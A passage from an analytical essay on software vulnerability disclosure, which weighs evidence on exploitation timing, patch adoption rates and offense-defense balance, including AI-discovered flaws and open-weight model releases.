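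The low rating for software, however, dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have improved greatly since then, so the rating is weak evidence about a release in 2026.

Judging releases by their marginal risk also conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice that researchers disregard the argument that a publication adds only a little to what is already available. Suppose ten developers release models that each increase some kind of fraud by 3%. Each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is small, but together they raise that fraud by 34%. Marginal risk correctly measures the effect of one release, but a rule for the whole field has to account for the combined effect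 of all releases.

A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can weaken a model's protections by training it further, and it recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations. It also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint.

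### Adapting society

If society cannot patch a habit the way it patches software, it may still be able to reduce the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. People can make misuse harder or riskier to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterward.

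In the case of the fake executive, police could make such frauds riskier by catching more of the people behind them. The company could require a call back before any large payment, and its bank could try to recover money already sent. People would still trust voices, but they could lose less money when that trust is misplaced. These measures would also work against criminals using an open-weight model, which no developer can recall.

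Societies can be slow to adapt to a new risk. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and measure the result. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. People who need to act may not know about a risk, institutions may lack money or expertise, and countries may fail to coordinate. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend releasing advanced models in stages to give society more time. Staged release helps only if people use that time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

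### When attackers and defenders both search harder

Shevlane and Dafoe compared fields, but the balance can also change within one field as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, used the search for software flaws as one of their main examples. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds D. On average, the number that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is

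A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if both find all 100, it is zero. More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but it eventually helps the defender, because few flaws are left that the defender hasn't found.

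Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can break through a thinly held line until the defender has enough troops to cover all of it. They did not expect the pattern everywhere. For example, if interceptors sometimes miss, doubling the number of missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through.

An AI tool that speeds up the search for flaws has much the same effect as both sides putting in more effort, so it could help attackers first and defenders later. Attackers' early advantage would be smaller if the tool led both sides to the same flaws, because defenders could then fix more of what attackers had found.

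Like Anderson's formula, this one leaves out the patch gap. If owners have installed only a share f of the fixes for the flaws defenders found, attackers can use A × (1 − f × D/N) flaws on a typical system.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if owners install every fix | Usable flaws if they install 80% | Usable flaws if they install half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
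| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If owners install half of the fixes or fewer, more searching by attackers and defenders never reduces the number of usable flaws. These figures are optimistic, because attackers can also study the patches to find flaws they had missed.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) raise a related objection, that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument assumes defenders invest more as a threat grows, which many companies do not. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Many such companies have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so these companies are now worth attacking.

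### Whether software is still easy to patch

The contrast between software and AI misuse depends on patches being quick and cheap. At least some vendors now write them faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox version released in April 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could find them all.

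If so, Firefox could reach the point where Garfinkel and Dafoe expected more searching to favor defenders. The fix counts so far are not evidence that it has. An earlier search with a weaker model led to only 22 fixes, so the jump to 271 mostly reflects how many flaws people had missed. A later search with a stronger model that found very few flaws would be better evidence. Garfinkel and Dafoe also noted that defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

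*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models software in which programmers keep adding flaws. If a team can fix 50 flaws a month and AI raises the number of genuine reports from 40 to 120, its backlog grows by 70 a month. Some of the increase may be temporary, because AI is uncovering flaws that have built up over years. Once those have been found, the workload depends on how fast new flaws enter the software.

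Faghani also simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI made discovery eight times faster. According to the paper's abstract, separating systems from one another can limit the spread of attacks more than faster repair does. But in the reported results, the risk score was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with separation, and 0.623 with both. The simulation used assumed values, not data from real companies, but its results are a reason not to treat separation as a substitute for patching.

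Speeding up defenders as much as attackers may not be enough either. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), speeding up only the attackers substantially raises the average number of open flaws, while making both sides four times faster leaves it unchanged. But a company would then suffer four times as many successful attacks a year, because everything happens four times as fast. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that defenders need to be fast at both finding and patching flaws, because being slow at either can let attacks grow without limit.

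The work of installing patches is increasing. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that organizations should prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Computer Weekly reported that he expected the surge to affect all types of software, including open source and online services. Many of the updates to software other than online services will take staff time at the organizations that Murphy and Stone worry about.

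Shevlane and Dafoe's description of software still fits a browser that updates itself, but it fits much less well for a factory with an old control system that nobody dares to switch off. The factory's owner is closer to the landlord with master-key locks. A published remedy is expensive and slow for the landlord to install, while burglars can use the published weakness at once.

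## Attack records before and after disclosure

Economic models of disclosure have to assume how attackers respond when a flaw becomes public. Several research teams have looked for that response in records of real attacks. Some found that attacks jumped after disclosure, others found that about the same number of attacks came earlier, and the most recent study found no increase. These findings may not conflict, because the teams compared different kinds of release. None of the teams could choose at random which flaws to publish, as doctors in a drug trial do with which patients get the drug.

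### When a secret flaw becomes public

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, began with an attacker deciding whether an attack is worth the trouble. Suppose a fraction n of all machines has the flaw, and the owners of a fraction θ of those have installed the patch. An attack on a random machine then succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). Each success is worth ρ to the attacker, each attempt costs c, and getting a working exploit in the first place costs C₀. An attacker who can make at most κ attempts will make all of them if

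κ × (ρn(1 − θ) − c) > C₀

and none otherwise.

A patch can both discourage and encourage attacks. As owners install it, θ rises and attacking becomes less worthwhile. But attackers can also learn from the patch, which lowers C₀, and if the flaw was secret, many of them first hear of it when the patch is released. Since attackers learn quickly and owners patch slowly, the authors expected attacks to spike and then decline, but acknowledged that theory alone could not determine the size of either change.

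The team used nine weeks of traffic, recorded between November 2002 and December 2003, from 14 honeypots, which are decoy machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They picked 328 flaws at random from ICAT, the database that Rescorla had used, searched the traffic for attempts to exploit each one, and found attempts on only 44.

When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks on it rose by about 0.25 per machine per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret over the same period. Attacks spiked when the patch came out and then gradually declined, as the model predicted.

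Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found far larger increases for flaws that attackers were already using in secret. They worked at the antivirus company Symantec, which had records of the programs downloaded by 11 million customers' computers. They searched these records for files known to exploit particular flaws and checked whether any had arrived before anyone disclosed the flaw. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

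The before and after figures are not quite comparable because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files for the period before disclosure, but antivirus detections for the period after. The largest proportional increases also started from small numbers. Before disclosure, attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws had reached no more than 102 computers per flaw, while attacks using the other three had reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million. Still, the number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws also rose sharply after disclosure. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras suggested that criminals were adding proven exploits to other malicious software.

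The secret attacks lasted about ten times as long as the month Rescorla had cited, which weakens Rescorla's case for silence. But most of them affected very few machines, which supports Rescorla's guess that secret exploitation usually does less damage than public exploitation. The two largest exceptions involved worms, the kind of attack Tödtmann thought Rescorla had overlooked.

In the newest study of this kind, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) examined 13 large US firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The main comparison group was Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per firm each month. The number of flaws attackers exploited did not change, which suggests that not every published flaw gives them a useful new opportunity.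 The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

Part of that fall is arithmetic, because the share halves when disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same. The unchanged number matters more, but quick exploitation is rare. At a rate of 1.4%, a firm that disclosed 30 flaws a month would see attackers quickly exploit one only every two or three months, so a modest increase would be hard to detect. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure. Mosk takes this as a sign that the model led defenders to flaws that attackers had not yet found. But Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk's check against large firms outside China gave similar results, though it had to stop before Anthropic widened access in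 June 2026.

All three findings can be true, because most flaws attract few attackers or none. USENIX's *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) describes attacks worldwide as roughly following a power law, with a few flaws drawing most of the attacks. Bilge and Dumitras studied only flaws that attackers had already chosen, while Mosk's firms published many that attackers had apparently overlooked and continued to ignore. In Rescorla's terms, the cost of public exploitation is close to zero for most flaws and very high for a few, so the average is a poor guide for a vendor deciding about a particular flaw.

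### Announcing a flaw before the patch exists

People sometimes announce a flaw before the vendor has finished, or even started, a patch. Arora and colleagues found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after the announcement when there was no patch, but 16 days after when a patch came out with the announcement. They concluded that attackers learn something from a patch that helps them build exploits faster. The averages are rough, though, because the two groups together included only 44 attacked flaws. Vendors may also have been quicker to patch the flaws that were easiest to exploit.

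The effect of a patch on attacks against an already public flaw is much less clear, because the estimate depends on the method. In a simple comparison of averages, a patch reduced attacks by 0.48 a day per machine. A regression that followed each flaw over time found an increase of 0.17 a day. When the researchers also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, they found a reduction of about 31 a day. They gave this last analysis the most weight and concluded that patching a known flaw is very beneficial. It probably is, but estimates that differ this much are weak evidence for it.

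Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used far more data to study a related question, whether full disclosure leads to more attacks than telling the vendor or security companies first. They matched 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms to flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper.

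After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found a slight decrease in the total. In an LSE Business Review article, the authors argued that full disclosure must also speed up countermeasures, since attackers give up on attacks that no longer work. They therefore did not conclude that telling the vendor first is always better. Attackers might also have moved on simply because newer flaws appeared.

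The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come earlier, because more machines are still unpatched. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 45 days, 86% of the machines are still vulnerable 10 days after the patch's release, but only 40% are after 60 days. Full disclosure could still do less harm overall if it made owners protect themselves much sooner, but a count of alerts doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

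Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a greater effect when people were reporting many flaws. They suggested that attackers may deliberately target busy periods, when security staff are overloaded. If so, announcing flaws without patches would be especially harmful during the surge of AI-discovered flaws that Whitehouse has warned about. The LSE article adds that poorer or less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm from disclosure.

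One heavily attacked flaw can distort a total like this. In a related study reported by LinuxInsider, Ransbotham examined 400 million alerts and found that attackers targeted flaws in open-source software about three days sooner than flaws in other software. On a security mailing list, dave (2010), writing from an address at the security company Immunity, objected that a single widely exploited bug in WordPress, a program for running websites, could skew the whole study. The objection is strongest for the volume of attacks and weaker for Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that attacks reached more firms, because each firm counts only once, however often it is attacked.

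### Publishing exploit code

A patch gives attackers a clue, while published exploit code can give them most of the attack. Researchers who publish such code often argue that it proves to vendors and owners that a flaw is real. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) examined whether it matters if the code comes out before the patch. For the 473 exploited flaws from 2019 that they studied, attacks spread 47 days earlier on average when it did. They proposed three hypotheses:

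1. Early exploit code leads owners to fix the flaw sooner, which helps defenders.
2. Early code leads security companies to write detection signatures sooner. (A signature is a description of an attack that lets sensors recognize it.) Sensors would then notice attacks that had been going on unseen, and attacks would only appear to start earlier.
3. Early code lets attackers start sooner.

A year later, *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, tested all three with data from nearly 500 organizations and a longer period of attacks. The average shift was now 98 days, and it kept growing over longer time horizons.

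The data did not support the first hypothesis. Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws when exploit code came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came out first. The half-lives were 112 and 97 days, respectively.

To test the second hypothesis, the researchers looked at when sensors first detected attacks on each flaw. If attacks had been going on unseen, many should have shown up as soon as a signature was in place. Sensors detected attacks on the first day for 17% of the flaws, so hidden attacks may explain a minority of cases. Kenna and Cyentia gave more weight to the finding that less than 0.2% of all detections fell on the first day. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if detections were spread evenly over two years, any one day would have about 0.14% of them, whether or not there had been earlier attacks. Their better evidence is that signatures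 tended to appear sooner when the patch came before the exploit code, which is the opposite of what the second hypothesis requires.

They could not reject the third hypothesis. Among flaws that attackers had exploited, those with public exploit code drew about 15 times as much attack activity as those without, at six times as many organizations. For flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, the ratio of attack activity was nearly 30 to 1. They concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch, and perhaps releasing it at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

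This goes further than the evidence. The 15-fold difference is between flaws with and without public code, so it doesn't show that publishing the code before the patch is worse than publishing it afterward. The 98-day shift does concern the order of events, but Kenna and Cyentia measured it from the release of the patch. Suppose attacks always begin 30 days after exploit code appears. If the code comes out 10 days after the patch, attacks begin 40 days after the patch, and if it comes out 50 days before the patch, they begin 20 days before it. That is a shift of 60 days, although attackers took equally long in both cases. Defenders are still worse off, but the delay might be the vendor's fault. Late patches could also explain why organizations took 10 days longer to fix these flaws, since Kenna and Cyentia counted from the flaw's publication.

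The findings therefore support withholding exploit code, but not withholding patches. Both volumes recommend waiting between releasing a patch and releasing the exploit code. The 2021 volume praises Google's Project Zero for giving organizations an extra 30 days to install patches before it publishes full details of a flaw.

### Differences between vendors

Kenna and Cyentia also measured how long organizations took to fix flaws in different vendors' products. The times varied so much that hardly any vendors were close to the average.

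| Vendor | Days until organizations had fixed half of the flaws | Days until they had fixed three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 153 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 180 |
| Apple | 128 | 184 |
| Mozilla | 187 | 619 |
| Cisco | 355 | 919 |
| Linux | 820 | 1,394 |
| Siemens | 908 | 1,146 |
| SAP | 991 | 1,286 |

Attack speed varied much less between vendors than repair speed. Kenna and Cyentia attributed Google and Microsoft's success to frequent automatic updates and well-established disclosure programs, and noted that industrial equipment, which Siemens makes, is harder to update.

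They also compared the pace of fixes with the pace of attacks. For each vendor, they plotted the share of flaws that organizations had fixed against the share of all eventual attack activity that had already happened. Fixes stayed ahead for all 24 months for Google and Microsoft, but for only three months for Siemens and WordPress. Being ahead does not mean that most machines are safe, because the comparison measures only pace. The 2020 volume notes that the first 20% of the organizations that attackers eventually reach could be two firms or 20,000.

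The table also shows that owners make the first half of the fixes quickly, but the rest can take many months. The earlier illustration of exposure missed this slowdown because it assumed a constant half-life. With a constant half-life of 15 days, owners would fix three quarters of the flaws in Google's products within 30 days, but they took 153 days.

Slow patching of the remaining machines greatly affects whether a release does more good than harm. In one case from the illustration, the half-life is 15 days and an exploit appears after 16 days. Suppose owners still fix the first half of the machines in 15 days, but each further halving takes 138 days, which matches Google's figures. Exposure in the first year then rises from about 10 machine-days to about 82, and the break-even chance of independent discovery rises from 5.6% to about 41%.

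That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Kenna and Cyentia's figures cover all flaws, and organizations may sensibly leave the harmless ones for last. Machines that are patched slowly may also be harder for attackers to reach. But even for the vendor whose customers patch fastest, the net effect of a release depends heavily on the owners who are slowest to patch.

### Attractive flaws and successful attacks

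The greatest difficulty in interpreting these records is confounding, where a third factor influences both things a researcher is comparing. A serious flaw in popular software attracts both attackers and people who write exploit code, so it would have more exploit code and more attacks even if no attacker ever used the published code.

Confounding can produce a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 flaws in popular programs draw 1,000 attacks each, and 900 flaws in obscure programs draw 10 each. Researchers publish exploit code for 60 of the popular flaws and 40 of the obscure ones, and the code has no effect on attacks. Flaws with public code would still average 604 attacks, against 54 for the others, an elevenfold difference. Kenna and Cyentia's 15-fold difference could be partly due to the same kind of confounding. Looking only at flaws that can be attacked remotely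 removes one source of confounding, but those flaws still differ in how many machines have them and how valuable those machines are. In the 2020 volume, Kenna and Cyentia attributed the burst of exploit code around a patch's release to a shared realization that the flaw was important.

Arora and colleagues followed the same flaw over time in some of their analyses, which removes constant differences between flaws, such as how popular the software is. This doesn't help if the prospect of attacks affects when the patch comes out. A vendor that hears of a coming attack may rush to release a patch, and attacks would then rise after the patch even if nobody had learned anything from it. Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison may have a similar problem. Someone who knows that attackers are already using a flaw has a good reason to tell everyone at once, and that alone might make attacks start sooner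 after full disclosure.

Sensors also miss many attacks on secret flaws, because they usually detect only attacks that somebody has already described. This can make the rise in attacks after disclosure look bigger than it was. Bilge and Dumitras partly solved this problem by searching old download records for files that Symantec identified later, but as a result, their figures before and after disclosure measure different things.

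Most of these records count attempted attacks, not damage. In Arora and colleagues' model, the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times n(1 − θ), where n is the share of machines running the affected software and θ is the share of their owners who are protected. Suppose n is 50% and a workaround already protects 20% of owners. Then 100 attempts produce 40 break-ins. If a patch raises the number of attempts to 150 but also raises the protected share to 60%, there are only 30 break-ins. A honeypot would record 50% more attacks even though break-ins fell by a quarter. Damage could also rise while the number of attempts stayed the same, if more of them targeted owners who had not patched.

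None of the teams could compare disclosure with permanent silence. Arora and colleagues picked their flaws from a public database, so even the ones they classed as secret were later published. Rescorla's argument for silence is strongest for flaws that nobody else would ever have found. Those flaws are missing from all of these records, because researchers cannot search for attacks on a flaw they have never heard of.

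## How fast flaws are exploited and patches installed

After a patch is released, how exposed systems remain depends mainly on how soon attackers have a working exploit and how soon owners install the patch. Security companies publish figures for both every year, but the best-known figure for exploit speed mostly covers attackers who did not need the patch to exploit the flaw.

### Why the average is negative

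Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant estimates that it was −7 days in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that a negative number means attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

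The mean time to exploit is the average time from a flaw's patch to its exploitation. It covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The 2024 analysis included 112 such flaws, according to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026).

A few very early attacks can pull such an average below zero even if most attacks come after the patch. Qualys, a company that sells patching tools, lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before its disclosure. If attackers first used one flaw 182 days before its patch and nine others 12 days after theirs, the mean would be −7.4 days.

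Mandiant's list probably contains a larger share of zero-days than that. The three flaws its investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days, and Kutscher links the falling mean to spies who target routers and other network equipment. Qualys examined 52 flaws with complete attack histories. Attackers had used 26 of them before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. Qualys acknowledges that flaws with such complete histories tend to be well known.

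Attackers who used a flaw before its patch existed cannot have learned about it from the patch, so the fall from 63 days to −7 is not evidence that releasing patches has become more harmful. It is slight evidence of the opposite, because once attackers are exploiting a flaw, somebody has already discovered it independently, and keeping the flaw secret does not protect anyone from those attackers.

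Attackers who learned from a patch would be among those who came later, and an average based only on first attacks leaves them out. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software as a zero-day in 2025, and three more exploited it after the patches came out in late July, according to Help Net Security. Qualys reports that groups linked to China used Follina, a 2022 Windows flaw, for about a month before its disclosure. Russian military intelligence followed soon afterward, and ransomware gangs adopted it later. Some of these later attackers may have studied the patch, but others could have learned from news reports or copied an earlier attack.

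### Attacks that follow publication

The security company VulnCheck publishes the full spread of times to exploitation instead of a mean, counting from the day a flaw's CVE record (the public catalog entry that gives it a standard number) appears. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that 23.43% of the flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 came under attack on or before that day, compared with about 29% for 2025. The table uses the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

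| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Of the flaws in 2026 that were not already under attack at publication, 80% had no known attack for at least a month. An owner who patched within that month would have been in time for most of them.

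The second row is more worrying. In half a year, attackers first exploited 75 flaws within a month of publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025, so the pace nearly doubled. If attackers were using AI to study patches, the resulting increase would appear in this row. Garrity grouped flaws by publication date and saw no acceleration. Attackers had exploited about 200 within 31 days, much as in 2024 and 2025. But that count appears to include flaws attacked before publication, so it could hide a shift from zero-days to N-days. Half a year is also too short to establish whether attacks are speeding up, particularly since VulnCheck keeps adding new sources of attack reports.

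The day of publication is only a rough substitute for the day of the patch. Garrity (2026) warns in *State of Exploitation 2026*, which covers 2025, that a flaw attacked on the day of publication is not always a zero-day. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple often announce a flaw and the attacks on it together, which puts many operating-system flaws in the first row. VulnCheck also published the records for 81 of the 884 flaws itself. If a record appears long after the flaw became known, an ordinary attack can look like a zero-day.

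These choices about what to count produce very different figures. Mandiant's mean for 2024 was −1 day, while the average from a tracker called Zero Day Clock for the same year was about 53 days. The tracker's average for 2026 is under 24 hours, according to an article that the security company Picus contributed to The Hacker News. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 is 80 days. None of these figures can simply be used in a model of disclosure as the time attackers need to build an exploit from a patch. That time must be measured from the patch's release and exclude attackers who already knew about the flaw.

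### Most flaws are never attacked

Averages of this kind also leave out the flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority. By Garrity's count, newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 amounted to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities that many organizations use to decide what to patch first. According to Qualys, the catalog held 1,517 flaws in February 2026, or 0.48% of all those published by then.

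The true share of flaws that are exploited is higher than any catalog shows, because every catalog misses some. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 and put CISA's total at 82. Even if the true number were several times VulnCheck's, most flaws would go unexploited.

Flaws that AI helped find seem no different so far. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3%. That number will probably grow, since the flaws are recent and many first attacks come more than a year after publication. For now, it is consistent with Mosk's finding that firms with early access to Mythos disclosed far more flaws, but attackers did not exploit more of them.

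### Half the machines in 45 days

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) is the most detailed study of patching on personal computers. It uses five years of records from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share data with Symantec. The records showed which versions of ten common programs, including web browsers, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word, were on each machine. For 1,593 vulnerabilities, the team tracked how the share of vulnerable machines shrank as updates arrived.

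It took a median of 45 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines. Owners who knew more about the danger patched faster, with medians of 18 days for security analysts and 24 for software developers. Most programs still had some machines that stayed unpatched for a long time. Chrome, which updated itself automatically in every version studied, was the only program to have 90% of vulnerable machines patched for more than 90% of its groups of flaws.

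Nappa and colleagues then measured what share of machines had been patched when exploits appeared. Across the 54 flaws for which they had exploit dates, the median was at most 14%. Dumitraș explains in *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching* that this is an upper limit because people usually notice an exploit some time after it comes out, and owners keep patching in the meantime.

As Dumitraș notes, the 14% measures opportunity for attack, not successful attacks. Most of the 54 dates came from a public collection of exploit code, and only 13 of the flaws had exploits that Symantec had seen in use. An unpatched computer may also have antivirus software or other protection. Still, the figure suggests that patches do not usually arrive before exploits.

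Owners can be persuaded to patch faster. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014, let outsiders read the memory of web servers that used a popular encryption library. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that 11% of the secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure. Patching slowed sharply after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable after nearly two months.

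About three weeks after the disclosure, the team began an experiment with the operators of some 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They emailed a randomly chosen group immediately and the others later. After about a week, roughly 40% of the notified group had patched, compared with 27% of those not yet emailed. Because the early group was chosen at random, this difference is much stronger evidence than a comparison of ordinary attack records. It suggests that whoever releases a patch can raise adoption with little effort by contacting the owners, although most of the notified operators still had not patched.

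### Recent figures

Organizations have become slower to finish patching the flaws that matter most. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) finds that in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The patching data covered more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop. Exploited flaws also became the most common way into an organization and started 31% of breaches.

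A flaw counts as fully fixed only once an organization has patched every affected machine, so the 26% makes patching look worse than a count of machines would. Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine, and published the share still unpatched at different times after CISA listed a flaw.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still unpatched, November 2023 to October 2024 | Still unpatched, November 2024 to October 2025 |
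|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

These percentages can be converted into exposure, as in the earlier illustration. If the points are joined with straight lines, the average machine was exposed for about 51 days over the first year in the earlier period and about 70 days in the later one. More than three quarters of the later period's exposure came after day 28, when two thirds of the machines were safe. Owners in that period had fixed half of the machines by roughly day 18. If they had continued to fix half of the remaining machines every 18 days, the average exposure would have been about 27 days.

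Abbasi (2026), who leads Qualys' research team, argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that owners are working as fast as before but have too much to do. The median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at 9 days, while the number of cases grew by 78% in a year. Owners fixed 30% more cases before CISA listed the flaw, but the share fixed that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Abbasi is probably right that volume is part of the problem, since Verizon also found that the median organization had 50% more catalog flaws to patch. But the steady 9-day median is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only cases that somebody eventually fixed. If owners had patched the easy machines as usual and neglected the hard ones, the median might still have stayed the same. Each year's flaws also affect different products, some of which are much harder to patch. Qualys also sells the automated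 patching it recommends.

If patches are delayed because there are so many of them, adding more can delay the rest. A developer whose AI model finds thousands of flaws may therefore slow the repair of flaws that others reported, and that delay counts toward the release's net harm. The work a release creates depends on the number of updates rather than the number of flaws. Mozilla put 271 fixes into one version of Firefox, which a user could install in a single step. Fixing one flaw in each of 271 products would have required 271 separate updates.

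Both datasets end in October 2025, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), so they describe patching before Mythos Preview and the surge of AI-discovered flaws that Whitehouse warned of. In 2023, the median time to fix a flaw from CISA's catalog was 174 days, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*. That figure, Verizon's 43 days and Qualys' 9 days measure different things, so the gaps between them don't mean that patching became four or nineteen times as fast. Only comparisons within one dataset are of much use for identifying a trend.

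### Why owners wait

The time to fix a flaw depends more on the type of machine than on the year. In Qualys' set of 52 flaws, the median was consistently under 14 days for ordinary computers, but often months for the equipment and software that a network depends on. It was 232 days for one flaw in Cisco's network equipment and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic server software.

A company can restart an office laptop at lunchtime, but restarting a server or a router may cut off everyone who depends on it. Many organizations therefore allow changes only at scheduled times, and they test each update first because it might break other programs. Dumitraș describes this as a conflict between reliability and security that every updating system has to manage. For instance, programs carry their own copies of shared code so that updating one program doesn't break another.

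Copies of the same code in different programs also cause delays. Adobe Reader contained the code that Flash Player used to show animations, so a flaw from 2011 affected both. Flash users began to receive the fix three days after disclosure and Reader users after nine, and the Reader update took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines. Someone who had updated Flash might reasonably have thought the problem was solved. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws that two programs shared. The second program's patch came a median of 11 days after the first, and sometimes as many as 118 days after. During that time, attackers could study the first patch to attack the second program.

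Forgotten copies of a program are even harder to patch. Printer software sometimes installed an old version of Adobe Reader so that people could open the manual. Nappa and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit these old copies even when the computer's main copy was up to date.

Some devices will never get a patch because their makers no longer support them. *How quickly do we patch* (Kopriva, 2025) tracked the number of internet addresses that appeared vulnerable to flaws in CISA's catalog over 30 months. For most flaws, the number fell slowly and then leveled off. The occasional sharp drops came when owners retired old systems, as with Microsoft's Exchange 2013 email server after support ended in April 2023. The scans are imprecise because they infer a system's version without testing it. Still, some of the apparent patching in such data is replacement, which depends on when organizations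 buy new systems.

Verizon's researchers suggest that there may be a limit to how fast organizations can fix these flaws. In a passage that the security company runZero quotes from the full report, they say that even the best organizations fix only 30% to 40% in the first week, and they compare this to the speed of light. The comparison is useful for work that people have to schedule, test and approve, but it does not hold for software in general, since some programs update themselves within days.

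### What hurrying can break

Owners have a reason to test patches before installing them. Taking a system down to get ahead of an exploit "is just a different outage", as the Picus article puts it. Even Cloudflare, an expert company, interrupted its own service while rushing to protect customers from React2Shell, although a single case does not show how often this happens.

Failures caused by bad patches are part of the harm of a release, though they rarely appear in discussions of disclosure. A hospital that loses its records system for a day because of a bad update is harmed even if no attacker ever tried to exploit the flaw. Waiting to install a patch, by contrast, usually does no harm but occasionally does a great deal.

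### Automatic updates

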